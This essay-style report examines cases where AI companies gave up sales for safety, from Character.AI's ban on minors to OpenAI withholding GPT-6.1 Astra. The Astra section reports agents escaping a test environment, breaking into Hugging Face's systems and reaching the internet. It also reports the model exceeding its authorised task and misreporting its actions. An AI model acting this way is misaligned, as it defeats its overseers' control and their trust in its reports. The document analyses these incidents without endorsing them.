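Character.AI's ban followed a year of lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. Two Texas families sued in December, and more families sued in September 2025. That month the Federal Trade Commission also ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots. The day before Character.AI announced its ban, two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions.

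No law in force required the ban. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, but it required much less, such as reminding minors every three hours to take a break. Character.AI may have been trying to prevent the Senate bill from passing, or it may have expected a similar law to pass anyway.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. A ban can prevent new claims of this kind, but it can't remove liability for past conversations.

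### Meta's AI characters

Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had deleted those passages, which it called mistakes.

New Mexico's attorney general, who had sued Meta over child safety in 2023, later filed with the court internal Meta messages about the characters. According to Reuters, the messages show that child safety staff objected in early 2024 to companions designed for romance. According to notes from one meeting, Mark Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. In another message, an employee wrote that the team had pushed for a control to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused and attributed the decision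 to Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that they also show Zuckerberg opposed explicit chatbots for younger users.

These messages are better evidence that Meta held back a safeguard than of why it did so. The meeting notes mention choice and avoiding censorship. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg pressed staff to loosen the limits to make the chatbots more engaging, which Meta disputed. No published document estimates how much parental controls would have reduced use of the chatbots.

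Meta announced parental controls in October 2025. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial was due to start, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, so some of their conversations probably moved there. Meta has not said how much the suspension reduced use of its products.

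### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI continued to serve teenagers but changed ChatGPT for them. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, filters and settings for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Teenagers can't turn off the sensitive-content filter. ChatGPT may suggest breaks, and OpenAI's rules prohibit it from using romantic language, implying that it has feelings or encouraging emotional dependence. Parents can receive alerts and set hours in which new chats open in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers.

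Several of these features should reduce engagement among teenagers, but OpenAI has not published a figure. The market is large, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a survey in which 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other consumer chatbot.

The institute, which belongs to the family media group Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the conversations where it should have. Parents linked to more than a dozen new accounts got no alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Tom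 Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that he recommends teenagers don't use the product (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The comparison also had no control group, so other changes to ChatGPT in the same weeks could explain some of the results that worsened. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it rates, though it says it has full control over what it publishes.

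Bot Mutiny reports that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but still invited users to stay in the chat, even during a crisis.

Teenagers can also escape some of the restrictions. A button labelled "Show me the answer" skips the tutoring, and deleting a short prefix bypasses the hours their parents set. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. These gaps protect OpenAI's sales, whether or not OpenAI left them for that reason.

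Closing the last gap could drive away adult customers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to teenagers. An age predictor that catches 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would restrict 400 teenagers and 475 adults. A company worried about annoying adults will set the predictor to flag fewer accounts, and so miss more teenagers.

### How lawsuits affect the timing

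In each case involving minors, the main restrictions came after lawsuits. On 26 August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. It added automatic age prediction in January 2026 and the teen version in August. Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued, a separate model for teenagers within days of the Texas lawsuit, and the full ban ten months after that.

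The profit test suggests why a lawsuit can change a company's decision even if its product hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot company earns $3 million a year from minors, and banning them would remove the risk of a $50 million judgment. If the company puts that risk at 2% a year, the ban saves $1 million a year in expected costs, less than the $3 million it gives up. If a court then lets a similar case proceed and the risk rises to 10%, the ban saves $5 million and becomes worthwhile. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida gave every company with teenage users reason to raise its estimate of the risk by refusing to dismiss most of Garcia's lawsuit and declining, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

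A lawsuit also makes it harder for the company to claim that it did not foresee the harm, which increases its legal risk from each later injury. AI companies that plaintiffs had already publicly accused had less reason than Liggett to fear that a safer product would look like an admission.

But the order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the safeguards. A widely reported death brings lawsuits, hearings and worried parents at about the same time, and some employees would have wanted to act anyway. Features such as age prediction also take months to build, so OpenAI may have started on some of them before the Raines sued.

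Lawsuits may also encourage companies to adopt safeguards they can show to a judge. A teen mode with parental alerts looks like reasonable care even if the alerts seldom arrive, much as TikTok's one-hour prompt could earn trust while barely reducing use. An independent assessment makes this defence harder, because a company that has read about failures in its safeguards can't later claim it didn't know about them. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post on new protections for teenagers published on 30 October, three weeks after the institute's report.

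### Anthropic stops selling to Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic began refusing any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer its services.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $100 million to $300 million would be 2 to 6%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure, and the company had reason to choose a high one if it wanted credit for the sacrifice. The real loss may also have been smaller because Anthropic could sell some of the freed computing capacity to other customers. Capacity was scarce,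 and the company had just begun to impose weekly limits on its heaviest subscribers.

Anthropic gave security reasons, arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its models could end up serving China's military. But it also wrote that such companies could use Claude to develop their own AI through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and then compete with American firms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in keeping those developers out, and its rules had not been enough to do so.

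The rule covers every majority Chinese-owned company, including retailers and game studios that will never build a rival to Claude. Refusing a retailer does little to prevent distillation, so competition alone doesn't explain the policy. Security concerns could explain it, and so could a wish to please the US government or to support the export controls on AI chips that Anthropic has long favoured. Those controls also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so its security and commercial interests are hard to distinguish.

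No law required Anthropic to turn these customers away, and no lawsuit preceded the decision. The Chinese developer Zhipu almost immediately offered Claude's users free credit and help with switching. The policy therefore kept some Chinese companies from using Claude, but they could still use other chatbots. It may also have lost Anthropic some goodwill among its staff. The researcher Yao Shunyu, who left for Google DeepMind that autumn, wrote that disagreement with the company's statements about China was about 40% of his reason for leaving.

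The restriction stayed in place after the initial publicity. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still saying that the company had chosen to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue because of it. Of these cases, it is the clearest example of a company accepting a lasting loss of sales, though the figure for the loss is Anthropic's own claim.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

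OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it would not release the newer model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CNN's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised task and accurately reporting what it had done.

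In July OpenAI revealed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to TechSpot. Reports of agents targeting American and Australian government websites followed in September. Then, on 20 September, an agent reached the internet from inside a training environment. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports in Japanese.

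According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI cancelled a model that customers could expect to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event. But OpenAI has not published a figure for lost sales, and there are two reasons to think the loss was modest.

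The company was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and an upgrade takes many of its customers from the previous version. Arrow's replacement effect therefore reduces the cost of withholding the upgrade. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned $50 million a month, including $40 million from people who would otherwise pay for GPT-6 Astra. Withholding it would then cost $10 million a month, plus the margin on any customers who left for a rival.

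OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, so it had little to gain from a product that would attract more customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in mid-September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was so high.

Many customers would have disliked the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. Withholding such a model can protect the developer's later sales as well as other people, so the decision is weaker evidence about demand-reducing safeguards than it first appears. Some customers, though, would no doubt have accepted the risk for a more capable agent.

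Customers also had to wait only a month or two longer than planned for an improved Astra. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Even a short delay matters when the leading model often keeps its place for only a few months. Later models may also be delayed, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

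Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that it was left to a private company. Trailing developers have strong incentives to release models that OpenAI would hold back. Jackson also points out that OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

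Some people suspected a publicity stunt to make the model seem powerful. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about AI safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman had argued two weeks earlier that a shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. In terms of the profit test, he was claiming that the gains from reputation (R) and from avoiding regulation (G) would exceed the lost margin.

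By the end of November OpenAI wanted its rivals to share the burden of pausing. It proposed common limits that no developer could pass without first showing that its safeguards were adequate. The company described its own training pause as a competitive disadvantage but didn't say how large, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

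### Anthropic narrows its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to hold back releases and stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. According to TIME, the company now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

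Competition was central to Anthropic's reasons. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also wrote that the science of measuring risk was less clear than it had hoped, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

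Anthropic's argument about rivals serves its own interests, though that doesn't make it wrong. It depends on how many of a paused developer's customers would move to less careful developers. If all of them did, the pause would protect nobody and the developer would lose its influence. But a pause also slows the developer's own contribution to progress, which rivals often copy, and it may make legislators take the danger more seriously.

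Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME the change suggested that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

The new condition limits the losses from a pause. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for up to three months without falling behind a rival, and the promise doesn't require a developer in second place to pause at all. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is leading. Dropping the old promise removed the risk of a large future loss. It didn't recover lost sales because, as far as outsiders know, the promise had never forced the company to stop training a model.

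OpenAI had protected itself in a similar way in April 2025, with a clause in its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). As in the repeated two-firm game, this threat of retaliation could in theory support cooperation. But it works only if the rival would prefer that both companies keep their safeguards. A developer that is far behind may not, and the clause would then allow the least careful company to lower the standard for everyone.

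Seven months after Anthropic narrowed its promise, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to slow down together, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed to further safeguards. Both companies seem more willing to give up sales when their competitors do too.

| Case | Given up | Size of the loss | Pressure that came first | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic chat | No figure | Italian data order, user complaints | Partly reversed within two months |
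| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | No figure; under 10% of users affected | Lawsuits, FTC inquiry, Senate bill | Full ban took effect on schedule |
| Meta, January 2026 | Teenagers' access to AI characters | No figure | Press reports, New Mexico lawsuit | Announced as a pause |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Some engaging features for ages 13 to 17 | No figure | Lawsuits over teenage suicides | In place, but testers found large gaps |
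| Anthropic, September 2025 | Chinese-controlled customers | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own estimate | No lawsuit or legal duty; security and competition concerns | Still in force in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure | Security breaches by its own agents | A delay; successor released in November |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing; it narrowed a promise to pause | No known sales lost under the old promise | Competition from rivals | The original promise lasted about two and a half years |
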